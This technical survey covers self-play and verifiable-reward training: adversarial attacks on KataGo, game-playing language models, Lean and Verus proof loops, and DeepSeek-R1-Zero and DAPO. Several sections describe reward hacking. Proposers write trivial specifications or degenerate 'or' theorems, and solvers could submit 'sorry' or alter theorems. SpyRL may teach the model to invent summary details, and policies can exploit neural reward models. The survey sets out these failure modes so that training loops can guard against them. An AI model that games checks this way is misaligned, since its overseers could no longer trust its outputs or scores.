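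Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched version and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary lets KataGo form a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. The amount of search is measured in visits, the number of simulations per move, and KataGo is superhuman with 4,096:

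| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search (patched) | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 (patched) | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million (unpatched) | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million (unpatched) | 72% | 50 |

Searching ten million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so more search isn't a practical defence. The adversary isn't good at Go, since human amateurs beat it. But it beats KataGo, which would beat those amateurs, so the three form a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, far above the skill level at which cycles were expected to fade. Finding the weakness took a lot of computation, though, equal to 14 percent of what KataGo's own training used.

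The attack also worked on other programs to some extent. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Human players used the attack much more successfully. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot with no computer assistance. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players have used the same attack against several more programs.

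KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after it was trained further, it won 47 percent of games against the new network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later KataGo networks and tried two more. One was an arms race of nine rounds, with adversary and victim taking turns to train. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from local patterns, with a vision transformer, in case the architecture was to blame. They trained new adversaries against each defended program:

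| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions (December 2023 network) | Gives up two stones to exploit the repetition rule | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions (December 2023 network) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions (May 2024 network) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
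| Nine-round arms race | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Attacks still beat every defence, though the defences made attacking harder. The arms race worked best. Its final victim beat the first eight adversaries, and the separately trained attack nearly always failed at 4,096 visits, but the victim remained vulnerable to new variations. People see only slight differences between the ring attacks, and a novice can learn to avoid them all, but each defended network seemed to learn the particular shapes in its training data. Searching for attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training against them, which limited how many variations the victim could train on.

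The transformer result shows that the convolutional network wasn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play itself is a likely cause, because an opponent that reasons identically never tests the positions both sides misjudge. This is plausible but unproven, since every program they attacked was trained by self-play. A comparison with an equally strong program trained in a league or by another population method would be a better test, and they recommend trying such methods.

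Anyone running a self-play loop for a game should reserve some compute to train an adversary against a frozen copy of the program.

### Language models that learn from games

Language models can also train on games whose rules decide the winner, but the aim is usually to improve reasoning on other tasks. They start from pretrained weights and normally play without tree search, so the only feedback is the result of the game. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), an early example, used Adversarial Taboo, in which an attacker tries to make a defender say a secret word without realizing it, while the defender tries to guess it. The model first learned both roles by imitation, then played against a copy of itself and trained on the winning episodes. Its scores on reasoning benchmarks rose after each of three such rounds.

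Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, dropped the imitation stage and updated the model continuously as it played. One model takes both sides in tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny poker game with three cards) and a simple trading negotiation. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1. Training ran for 400 steps of 128 samples each. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on 25,000 games played by the larger Qwen3-32B. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning:

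| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play on tic-tac-toe and a three-card poker game improved competition mathematics scores by 8 to 10.5 points for base models, but by only 1.4 to 2 points for the two models that had already been through further training. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to reason at length and finish with a usable answer, which other kinds of training also teach. The game results are consistent with this. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3-4B trained by self-play won 59.5 percent of matches on average across six games, compared with 18.7 percent for its base model and 57.6 percent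 for the instruction-tuned version, which had no game training.

The choice of opponent matters. Training against random moves made the model collapse, and training against a fixed model stopped helping once the model learned to exploit it. Liu and colleagues also report that the self-play model won 51 to 52 percent of games against its version from 16 steps earlier, and take this as a sign that the opponent got harder to beat as the model improved. A model that had stopped learning would score about the same, so the benchmark results are better evidence of progress.

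Skills learned in one game often did not transfer to others. A model trained only on tic-tac-toe beat Gemini in 56.6 percent of tic-tac-toe games but only 24.4 percent of Kuhn poker games, hardly better than the base model's 21.5 percent. Training on all three games raised the Kuhn poker win rate to 53.9 percent.

The main instability in these experiments was "thinking collapse", in which the model stops writing out its reasoning and gives only a move. In runs with plain policy-gradient updates, reasoning fell from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and average benchmark scores fell from 44 to 40 percent. Keeping a separate baseline for each game and role prevented this. Responses stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and scores rose from 40 to 47 percent. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe earns 0.4 on average and the second −0.4. With one shared baseline of zero, a win has an advantage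 of 1 for either player, so the first player gets credit for moving first. With separate baselines, a win has an advantage of 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second.

SpyRL extends the idea to summaries and stories, which no program can mark. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the party game Who Is the Spy? for five players, all copies of one model. Four receive a full document, and the spy receives one with a fifth of the text masked. Each player writes a summary, and all five then vote on who had the incomplete document. A program chose the spy, so it can check the votes, and each correct vote earns a reward of 1.

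The writers' rewards depend on the votes. Suppose both of the reward's constants are 1, and the spy gets three votes, two of the other writers get one each and the remaining two get none. The spy's reward is then −2.5, the writers with one vote get 0.125 each and those with none get 1.125 each, for a total of zero. The writing reward is only as reliable as the voters, who are in effect a learned judge, though one trained on a task with known answers. Training alternates between writers and voters so that they don't both change at the same time.

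Qwen3-4B's score for overlap with reference summaries rose from 30.2 to 36.7 on a benchmark of government reports. In a blind test of creative writing, ten doctoral students preferred the trained model to the untrained one for 80 to 85 percent of prompts. A version of the game based on mathematical texts raised the average score across seven reasoning benchmarks by 9 points for Qwen3-4B and 6 points for Qwen3-8B.

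The gains from one task did not always carry over to others. After training on the mathematics game, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote worse summaries and worse stories, with its stories winning only 40.9 percent of comparisons against those of its untrained version. Training on either summaries or stories slightly improved the other.

SpyRL may also teach the model to invent plausible details in summaries. The same model plays the spy and the other writers, and as the spy it gets more reward when it hides gaps in its information. Overlap with a reference summary is a weak test for invented facts, so anyone using this method should check the summaries against the source documents.

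## Proofs and verified programs: loops with a formal checker

Most loops that use a proof checker in place of a game's rules use Lean, in which a theorem is a precise formal statement and its proof is code. The solver usually writes tactics, short commands such as "use induction on n", and Lean expands them into a complete proof. A small program called the kernel then checks every step, so a bug elsewhere in Lean can't get a false step accepted. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes acceptance by such a kernel as a much stronger guarantee of correctness than a plausible argument.

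### What acceptance means

A loop still needs a careful definition of success. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof with only a warning, so the reward has to exclude any proof that contains it. The solver must also not change the theorem. AlphaProof Nexus, a 2026 Google DeepMind system, marks the regions of a Lean file that its agent may edit and keeps the rest of the statement fixed, as *h1* (2026) describes.

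A rejection from Lean is less informative than an acceptance, because Lean may run out of time on a valid proof. On one of the six Erdős problems that *h1* used for its comparison, every attempt by its own system timed out. A valid proof can also fail after Lean's library changes. When a reader pasted one of DeepMind's published proofs into a newer version, it failed because a tactic now behaved differently, and Wieser (2025), in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, pointed him to the version DeepMind had used. A loop should therefore use the same version of Lean and its library throughout.

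The kernel checks only the formal statement, so it would accept a proof that every whole number above 5 and below 3 is prime. The theorem is valid because no such number exists. Statements with contradictory premises like these are solvable in Lean, and Bailey and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to count them as solvable when it screened their translated problems.

Problems that require finding an answer cause similar trouble. If the task is to find all pairs of numbers with some property, the formal statement has to name the pairs. A solver allowed to fill in this part might write "the set of all pairs with that property" and prove the statement in one line. The kernel also accepts any correctly proved theorem, however trivial, so a loop that generates its own theorems needs another way to select those worth proving.

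### AlphaProof

DeepMind presented AlphaProof in 2024 and published its method in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with the search and learning used in AlphaZero.

A fine-tuned Gemini model produced the training problems by translating about a million human-written problems from ordinary language into Lean, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Nature Asia (2025) reports 80 million formal statements, or about 80 per problem if both figures describe the same collection. Many translations must have been wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement, which AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove. A bad translation therefore makes the practice less relevant but doesn't cause a false proof to be rewarded.

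In the search tree, each node is a proof state (what remains to be proved) and each branch is a tactic. Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals, all of which need proofs. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this an AND node and explains that the search works first on the subgoal with the worst value estimate. The search has to pick the hardest subgoal itself, whereas in chess the opponent picks the hardest reply. Suppose induction leaves a base case that looks two steps from a proof and an inductive step that looks fifteen steps away. The search starts with the inductive step, because if that fails, proving the base case is wasted effort.

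The model then trains on each proof that Lean accepts. For the hardest problems, DeepMind kept this loop running during the contest on variations of each problem until AlphaProof found a full proof. Bailey and colleagues note that a fixed Gemini model wrote those variations.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. Contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours, while the systems took up to three days on some problems.

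People also translated the contest problems by hand. Four of the six asked for an answer as well as a proof. For those, according to a passage from the *Nature* paper that a reader quotes in Wieser's thread, DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python, generate hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof had to find which of these it could prove, but it didn't have to generate them.

Lean provers have improved a lot since then. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent have each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Aarhus University reports that AlphaProof Nexus has resolved long-standing open problems in mathematics. The experiments below use much smaller models and are more useful for understanding how a loop behaves than for judging how good provers have become.

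### Inventing theorems

Training on a fixed set of theorems eventually stops improving a prover. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) gives the hypothetical example of a prover trained on 100 known theorems plus Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem about sums of primes. The prover would stop progressing once it had mastered the 100, because no small improvement would let it prove Goldbach's conjecture. It needs intermediate statements that help with the conjecture and aren't too hard for it yet.

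Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, saw this plateau in expert iteration, in which a model samples proofs, fine-tunes on the correct ones and repeats. Correct proofs of the remaining theorems become too scarce to learn from. Their Self-play Theorem Prover, STP, adds a proposer, which papers on theorem proving call a conjecturer:

1. Give the proposer a theorem that the solver has already proved, and have it write a related conjecture.
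2. Let the solver attempt the original theorems and the new conjectures.
3. Fine-tune the solver on the proofs that Lean accepts.
4. Train the proposer towards conjectures that the solver can only just prove.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that most theory of self-play concerns zero-sum games, whereas the proposer and solver here cooperate. Because their scores aren't zero-sum, both can do well without learning anything useful, for example when the proposer writes contrived statements and the solver sometimes proves them.

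*LeanConjecturer* (2025) lists two weaknesses of STP: its conjectures tend to cluster on a few topics even when the seed theorems are varied, and training can become unstable because the data keep changing. According to *AI for Mathematics* (2026), strong agents have largely saturated miniF2F, a popular set of competition problems, so comparing STP with newer systems on it would no longer be very informative. Bailey and colleagues compared STP directly with their own method on 3,323 harder problems. STP was ahead for roughly the first million generated proofs and behind after that, so its weaknesses may not matter much in a short run.

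### Verified programs

The same idea works for software if someone can write down exactly what a program should do. Verus checks programs written in Rust, a systems programming language, against a formal specification. The specification has preconditions, which define the permitted inputs, and postconditions, which state what must be true of the output. If Verus accepts a program, the program meets its specification on every permitted input, not just those in a test suite.

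Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, built a loop around Verus with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a model of 3 billion parameters:

1. The solver writes 10 programs for each specification, along with the annotations that Verus needs to check them.
2. Each specification gets a label based on its solve rate: easy (at least 80 percent), medium (20 to 80), hard (above zero but below 20) or impossible (zero).
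3. The original model is the starting point for a fresh round of fine-tuning, on one accepted program per specification.
4. The proposer sees 12 labelled specifications, three of each kind, and writes a new one at a requested difficulty. A quarter of the requests go to each level.
5. A filter removes duplicates and malformed specifications, and the others join the pool.

The solver was fine-tuned on accepted programs rather than trained with GRPO because Verus rejects some correct programs, and GRPO would have penalized the solver for those. The proposer's weights stay fixed, and only the examples in its prompt change.

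The starting specifications came from human-written problems, but the solver never trained on human-written solutions. In the table, the prompted baseline is AlphaVerus, an earlier system that shows a model 50 worked examples without training it. Expert iteration is the same loop without a proposer. The scores are the percentage of single attempts that Verus accepts:

| Test set | Specifications the loop starts from | Prompting | Expert iteration | With proposer |
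|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus (274 problems) | The test set's own | 24.1 | 34.5 | 65.6 |
| MBPP-Verified (78) | The test set's own | 6.5 | 3.8 | 36.8 |
| HumanEval-Verified (85) | The test set's own | 7.2 | 5.6 | 19.1 |
| MBPP-Verified (78) | Dafny2Verus | 6.5 | 11.0 | 25.3 |
| HumanEval-Verified (85) | Dafny2Verus | 7.2 | 11.0 | 16.2 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 9.6 times comes from the second row. That figure overstates the method's benefit, because expert iteration did worse than prompting alone on those 78 problems. The last two rows are better evidence, because the solver had not seen those specifications. With the proposer, scores in those rows were 2.3 and 1.5 times those of expert iteration.

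The checker mattered more than any other part of the loop. When Wilf and colleagues trained on every program the solver wrote, whether or not Verus accepted it, the Dafny2Verus score fell from 65.6 to 31.8. Keeping the same examples in the proposer's prompt throughout lowered it to 55.0, and removing the difficulty labels lowered it to 60.2. Spreading 1,000 invented specifications over five rounds instead of one raised the score from 21.0 to 42.3.

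### Can trivial specifications exploit the reward?

Wilf and colleagues call their training signal "non-exploitable". This is true of the solver if Verus has no bugs, because a program that violates its specification gets no reward. But a model also writes the specifications, and these can be too weak.

Their example is a function that finds the largest element of a list. Its postconditions require that no element exceeds the result and that the result appears in the list. If the proposer omitted the second condition, a program that always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest number the type can hold, would count as correct. If the preconditions required the list to be both empty and non-empty, any program would pass, because no input would be permitted.

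The filter probably wouldn't catch either mistake. It replaces the program with a stub that Verus accepts without checking its body, which shows that the specification is well formed but not that it rules anything out.

Trivial specifications should do limited damage in this loop. The solver would pass such a specification on all 10 attempts, so the specification would be labelled "easy" and add one worthless program to the fine-tuning data. The proposer earns no reward, so nothing pushes it to write more of them. The gains on unseen test sets show that the solver learned something from many of the invented specifications.

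Still, trivial specifications may be common. Specifications meant to be easy had an average solve rate of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.47. The maximum possible standard deviation for that average is about 0.50, so most of these specifications must have been solved nearly always or nearly never. Some of those solved nearly always could well be trivial. A quick check would be to try a few stock programs on every new specification, such as one that returns zero and one that returns its input, and have somebody read any specification that one of them satisfies.

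Rewarding a proposer for difficulty would discourage trivial tasks, but it creates an incentive to write contrived ones.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues studied this problem over unusually long runs. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts with a fixed set of theorems and tries to prove as many as possible. Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained extensively on Lean, serve as solver, proposer and guide. One round goes like this:

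1. For each theorem that the solver has never proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related one.
2. The solver makes 8 attempts at each of the 3,323 original theorems and each invented one, and Lean checks them.
3. The guide grades each invented theorem against the target that prompted it.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems with a solve rate of at most one half. The proposer trains on its own reward, while the guide stays fixed.

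The proposer's reward is a solve-rate term multiplied by the guide's score. If s is the solve rate, the first term is 1 − s, except that it is zero when the solver never succeeds or when s is among the highest 30 percent in the batch. The guide rates relevance from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundant premises as 0 (none) or 1. Its score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

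with a minimum of zero, and a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. Here are some examples, assuming that none of the solve rates falls in the excluded top 30 percent:

| Proofs out of 8 | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | Solve-rate term | Guide score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.750 | 6 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.875 | 2 | 1.75 |
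| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Because the two terms are multiplied, a theorem's difficulty can't make up for a useless conclusion. The rewards are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each batch.

The main measure is the cumulative solve rate, the share of the 3,323 theorems that the solver has proved at least once. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to it:

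R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the number of generated proofs, R₀ is the starting solve rate, C_mid is the midpoint of the rise, and B is its steepness. A is the asymptote, the level the curve would approach with unlimited computation. Self-Guided Self-Play had an asymptote 7 percent higher than that of the best of three reinforcement learning baselines, which trained the same solver on the original theorems alone.

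The baseline failed to prove 1,346 of the theorems in 4 million generations. Self-Guided Self-Play proved about 130 of these, almost 10 percent, but it had 8 million generations. The comparison also favours the new method because it covers only theorems that one baseline run missed, and a second baseline run would probably have proved a few of them by luck.

After 6.3 million generations, the 7-billion-parameter solver had also proved more theorems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. But the larger model had 4 attempts per theorem, while the smaller one had about 1,600 over 200 rounds. The result shows how many theorems on a fixed list a small model can prove over a long training run, but it doesn't show that the small model is the better prover.

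### What happens without the guide

Bailey and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the guide, the proposer's reward depended only on the solve rate, and its theorems degenerated after about 4 million generations. The share of theorems with "or" in the conclusion rose above 80 percent, compared with under 10 percent in the original set, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. Given one target about the sides of a triangle, the full method produced a related theorem that assumed an order for the side lengths, a case required for the full proof, while the version without a guide produced a convoluted set of alternatives.

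Lean accepted only valid proofs throughout, so the proposer degenerated even though the checker was sound. Long lists of alternatives probably score well because proving "A or B or C" requires a proof of only one of them, and the solver has to find out which. The solver succeeds occasionally, which the solve-rate term rewards, but it learns little that would help with the target. Without a guide, the proposer supplied more solvable theorems than the full method did, but the solver proved fewer targets.

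The effect on the final result was much smaller than the effect on the theorems. The fitted asymptote fell 1.6 points, from 67.1 to 65.5 percent. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the full run's curve 100 times on random halves of its data, the asymptote varied with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percent. If the other curve is equally uncertain, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the drop could be noise. The full method still led at every stage of training, which suggests the guide helps somewhat. It may help more in longer runs, since the degeneration began only about halfway through.

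Most of the gain seems to come from showing the proposer an unsolved theorem. When Bailey and colleagues removed both the unsolved theorem and the guide, and asked only for theorems that were neither trivial nor too hard, the method did no better than the baseline. The proposer still wrote many difficult theorems, but they didn't help with the target theorems.

Another experiment kept the proposer fixed, as AlphaProof did during the contest. A proposer that never trains can't learn to exploit its reward, so this prevents degeneration. The method beat the baseline but did worse than training the proposer without a guide. As the solver mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer could write, fewer of them were useful for training. A fixed proposer may be good enough for a few days' work on one problem, but over a long run it leaves the solver with little to learn from beyond the original set.

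There is also some direct evidence that the invented theorems help. Among the last 300 targets that the solver proved, it could train on theorems written for a target more often as it came closer to proving that target. You would expect this if the theorems served as stepping stones, but a solver improving in that area for other reasons would show the same pattern.

### How the solver can starve the proposer

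The solver's training can also cause the proposer to fail. Bailey and colleagues tried the full method with CISPO, which uses GRPO's group advantages but clips differently. The solver's entropy collapsed, and the fitted asymptote was essentially the same as for CISPO without invented theorems.

The proposer needs variety among the solver's attempts because it gets no reward when the solve rate is 0 or 1. Suppose the solver has a 30 percent chance of proving a theorem and makes 8 independent attempts. They all fail only about 6 percent of the time (0.7⁸) and almost never all succeed, so the solve rate is nearly always between 0 and 1. A solver that has lost its variety writes almost the same proof 8 times, so the solve rate is either 0 or 1 and the proposer can't learn which theorems would be useful.

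The best-performing algorithm, in step 4 above, ignores theorems that the solver already proves more than half the time, so it doesn't keep making the solver more certain of proofs it has mastered. With this algorithm, the solver's entropy fell slowly when it trained on the original theorems alone and stayed stable when the proposer supplied new ones. New theorems seem to keep the solver's attempts varied, which in turn gives the proposer a reward to learn from. Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO might still work with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, but they didn't test this. Plotting the distribution of solve rates on the invented tasks is useful in such a loop, because a pile-up at 0 and 1 shows that the proposer is running out of training signal.

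### The human work behind the loop

Self-Guided Self-Play still relied on human work. Most of its 3,323 theorems come from a collection of human-written problems, ranging from school exercises to undergraduate mathematics. Before the GPT-5 mini screening, two other provers had removed the easy problems. This probably also removed many that a translation error had made trivial. One of the provers also tried to prove the negation of each problem, and any success showed that the original was false.

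Bailey and colleagues found that the solver kept getting caught in infinite loops with Lean's `try` tactic, so they gave no reward for proofs that used it. They wrote the guide's instructions similarly, reading invented theorems during a long trial run and adding a penalty for each flaw they noticed. One rule sets the score to zero for long lists of unrelated alternatives, to prevent the failure that appeared when they removed the guide. Since the guide doesn't learn, a new kind of degenerate theorem could keep earning reward until someone noticed it and changed the instructions.

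## Zero-setting RLVR: training a base model on checkable answers

In zero-setting RLVR, people supply a fixed set of tasks with known answers. The model has no opponent and invents no tasks, so this isn't self-play in the strict sense. GRPO compares the model's attempts only with each other, scoring each one against the average of its group. Many proposer-solver loops train their solver in much the same way, so they can have the same problems.

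### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero procedure

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Its pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the training that followed:

1. Put each question into a template that asks for reasoning between one pair of tags and a final answer between another. The template contains no worked example and no advice on how to reason.
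2. Sample 16 responses to each question.
3. Reward a correct final answer, or code that passes its tests.
4. Add a format reward, with the same weight, for putting the reasoning inside its tags.
5. Compute GRPO advantages and update the model. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 updates.

The run took 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000 in rental costs, not counting pretraining.

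DeepSeek's researchers said they avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because policies learn to exploit such models in large-scale training, and because retraining the models takes compute and complicates the pipeline. They saw this exploitation while training for helpfulness, when the reward kept rising as performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. They therefore used preference rewards for only the final 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's last training stage. Rule-based checks also make errors, but they usually give a policy less to exploit.

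On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest with 30 problems a year, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Majority voting over 16 answers raised it to 86.7 percent. These were leading results in January 2025, but *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists six models above 95 percent on the 2026 contest.

The model's responses also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, so the old limit had probably been restricting both. The model may have already learned to check its work during pretraining, since DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining text contained a lot of reasoning, including some answers written by OpenAI's models. Researchers still dispute whether RLVR adds abilities that the base model lacks.

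### Why R1 added a cold start

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the two main languages of its pretraining text. The reward didn't discourage this, because a garbled solution with the right answer received the same reward as a clear one.

For R1, DeepSeek therefore prepared a cold start, a set of worked examples for the model to imitate before reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled R1-Zero's solutions to thousands of prompts and kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more to match, and people checked the results. The reinforcement learning that followed included an extra reward for the share of words in the target language. The table shows the scores at each stage:

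| | R1-Zero | Cold start only | After reasoning RL | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| Open-ended questions (ArenaHard) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

Imitation made the model much better at following instructions but much worse at mathematics, a decline DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss, but R1 still finished only 2 points ahead of R1-Zero on AIME, and R1-Zero did better on Chinese olympiad problems (88.1 to 78.8 percent) and graduate-level science questions (75.8 to 71.5). DeepSeek says it added the cold start mainly for product reasons, which is consistent with these scores. A team that has a strong base model and needs only correct answers can probably skip the cold start.

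### How many prompts and answers

Three open projects show how much material the method needs:

| | R1-Zero | Open-Reasoner-Zero | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Qwen2.5, mainly 7B and 32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Prompts | 80,000 or more | 129,000 | 17,000 |
| Subjects | Mathematics, code, science, logic | Mathematics, reasoning puzzles | Mathematics |
| Algorithm | GRPO | PPO | Modified GRPO |
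| Rollouts per question | 16 | 64 | 16 |
| KL penalty | 0.001 | None | None |

The size of R1-Zero's training set is unclear. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 mathematics, 17,000 coding, 22,000 science and 15,000 logic prompts, or 80,000 in total. But DeepSeek counts 10,400 updates of 32 questions each as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions.

The mathematics problems came from exams and contests held before 2023. Coding problems needed tests, which contest sites often don't publish. For 7,655 coding problems without published tests in its R1 data, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs to generate test inputs. It used existing correct submissions to remove invalid tests, then kept the tests that incorrect submissions failed.

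For *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gathered problems from public datasets and past contests and added puzzles generated by programs. They removed proofs and multiple-choice questions, which their checker couldn't mark reliably, and problems that a language model solved too often or never. After 1,100 updates, they trained the 32-billion-parameter model for another 100 on about 13,000 questions that it had answered correctly fewer than 4 times in 64. Large groups of sampled answers matter for such questions because, at a solve rate of 3 in 64, a group of 16 contains no correct answer 46 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a group of 64.

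ByteDance's *DAPO* takes its problems from the web and official contest pages and converts their answers to integers. For example, if the original answer is 11 − 2√6, the new question gives the form k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19. This makes the question easy to mark, but its wording reveals the form of the original answer.

Hu and colleagues found that training on the MATH dataset alone soon plateaued, while training on their larger and more varied set kept producing gains. The ByteDance group reached 50 percent on AIME 2024 with far fewer questions, so difficulty and clean answers probably matter as well as quantity.

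Hu and colleagues also claim to have beaten DeepSeek's zero-setting run on Qwen2.5-32B with a tenth of the training steps. But each of their steps used 8,192 rollouts, compared with DeepSeek's 512, so their run used about 1.6 times as many rollouts in total. Rollouts are a better measure of the compute used in such runs than steps, and tokens are better still.

Tang and colleagues describe their training as free of human-annotated data, although they check responses against reference answers. Checking responses against a vote instead would remove the need for reference answers but risk consensus collapse.

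### Why the policy narrows

When the ByteDance group first trained Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO, the model scored only 30 percent on AIME 2024. Its entropy fell quickly, and for some questions its responses became nearly identical to one another.

Suppose a model uses algebra in 75 percent of its attempts at one type of question and geometry in the other 25 percent. Algebra works 60 percent of the time and geometry 40 percent. The mean reward is 0.55, so before normalization an algebra attempt has an average advantage of +0.05 and a geometry attempt −0.15. Updates keep shifting probability towards algebra until the model stops trying geometry, and the entropy of the choice falls from 0.56 nats to zero. The model may then fail on harder questions that need geometry.

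Entropy would have risen at first if geometry, the less likely method, had been the better one. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) shows that, in general, rewarding an output sharpens the distribution if the output was already likely and flattens it if it was unlikely. A pretrained model's likely answers also tend to be its better ones, so training usually sharpens the distribution. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) found that in GRPO runs, updates that lowered entropy consistently outweighed those that raised it.

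*What Broke & Why* describes a feedback loop in which a policy with less variety finds fewer new solutions, so training reinforces an even narrower set. The learning signal then disappears on hard questions. At a solve rate of 8.3 percent, half of all groups of 8 rollouts contain no correct one. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses this threshold to predict which models will stall. Its models were all trained on demonstrations first, and those with more of this training collapsed more severely, so starting from a base model may be an advantage.

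Clipping also affects entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model with random rewards and a 3-billion-parameter model with real ones. In both, the upper clipping limit lowered entropy and the lower limit raised it, so clipping causes part of the narrowing regardless of which answers are correct.

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a curve to runs without any entropy control:

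R = −a·e^H + b

Here R is the benchmark score, H is the entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. The score rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of b − a at zero entropy. On this curve, a model that starts at an entropy of 1 has made 62 percent of its possible gain by the time entropy reaches 0.5. More training can't raise the score above this maximum unless something changes the curve.

The final *DAPO* run did not follow this pattern, since its accuracy improved while its entropy slowly rose. The curve therefore probably describes runs without measures to prevent entropy collapse, rather than all runs. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* also links more severe collapse to worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is right.

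### The remedies

*DAPO* introduced an asymmetric clipping band called Clip-Higher, which raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 in one round instead of 0.012. If it rises by the maximum each round, it reaches 0.5 after 16 rounds instead of 22. *DAPO* kept the lower limit because relaxing it would let training push some tokens' probabilities to zero.

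Dynamic sampling, the group's other main remedy, replaces questions whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. If 40 percent of questions are like that, filling a batch of 512 takes about 853 questions. The group added its changes one at a time:

| Change | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore responses cut off by the length limit | 36 |
| Clip-Higher | 38 |
| Gradual penalty near the length limit | 41 |
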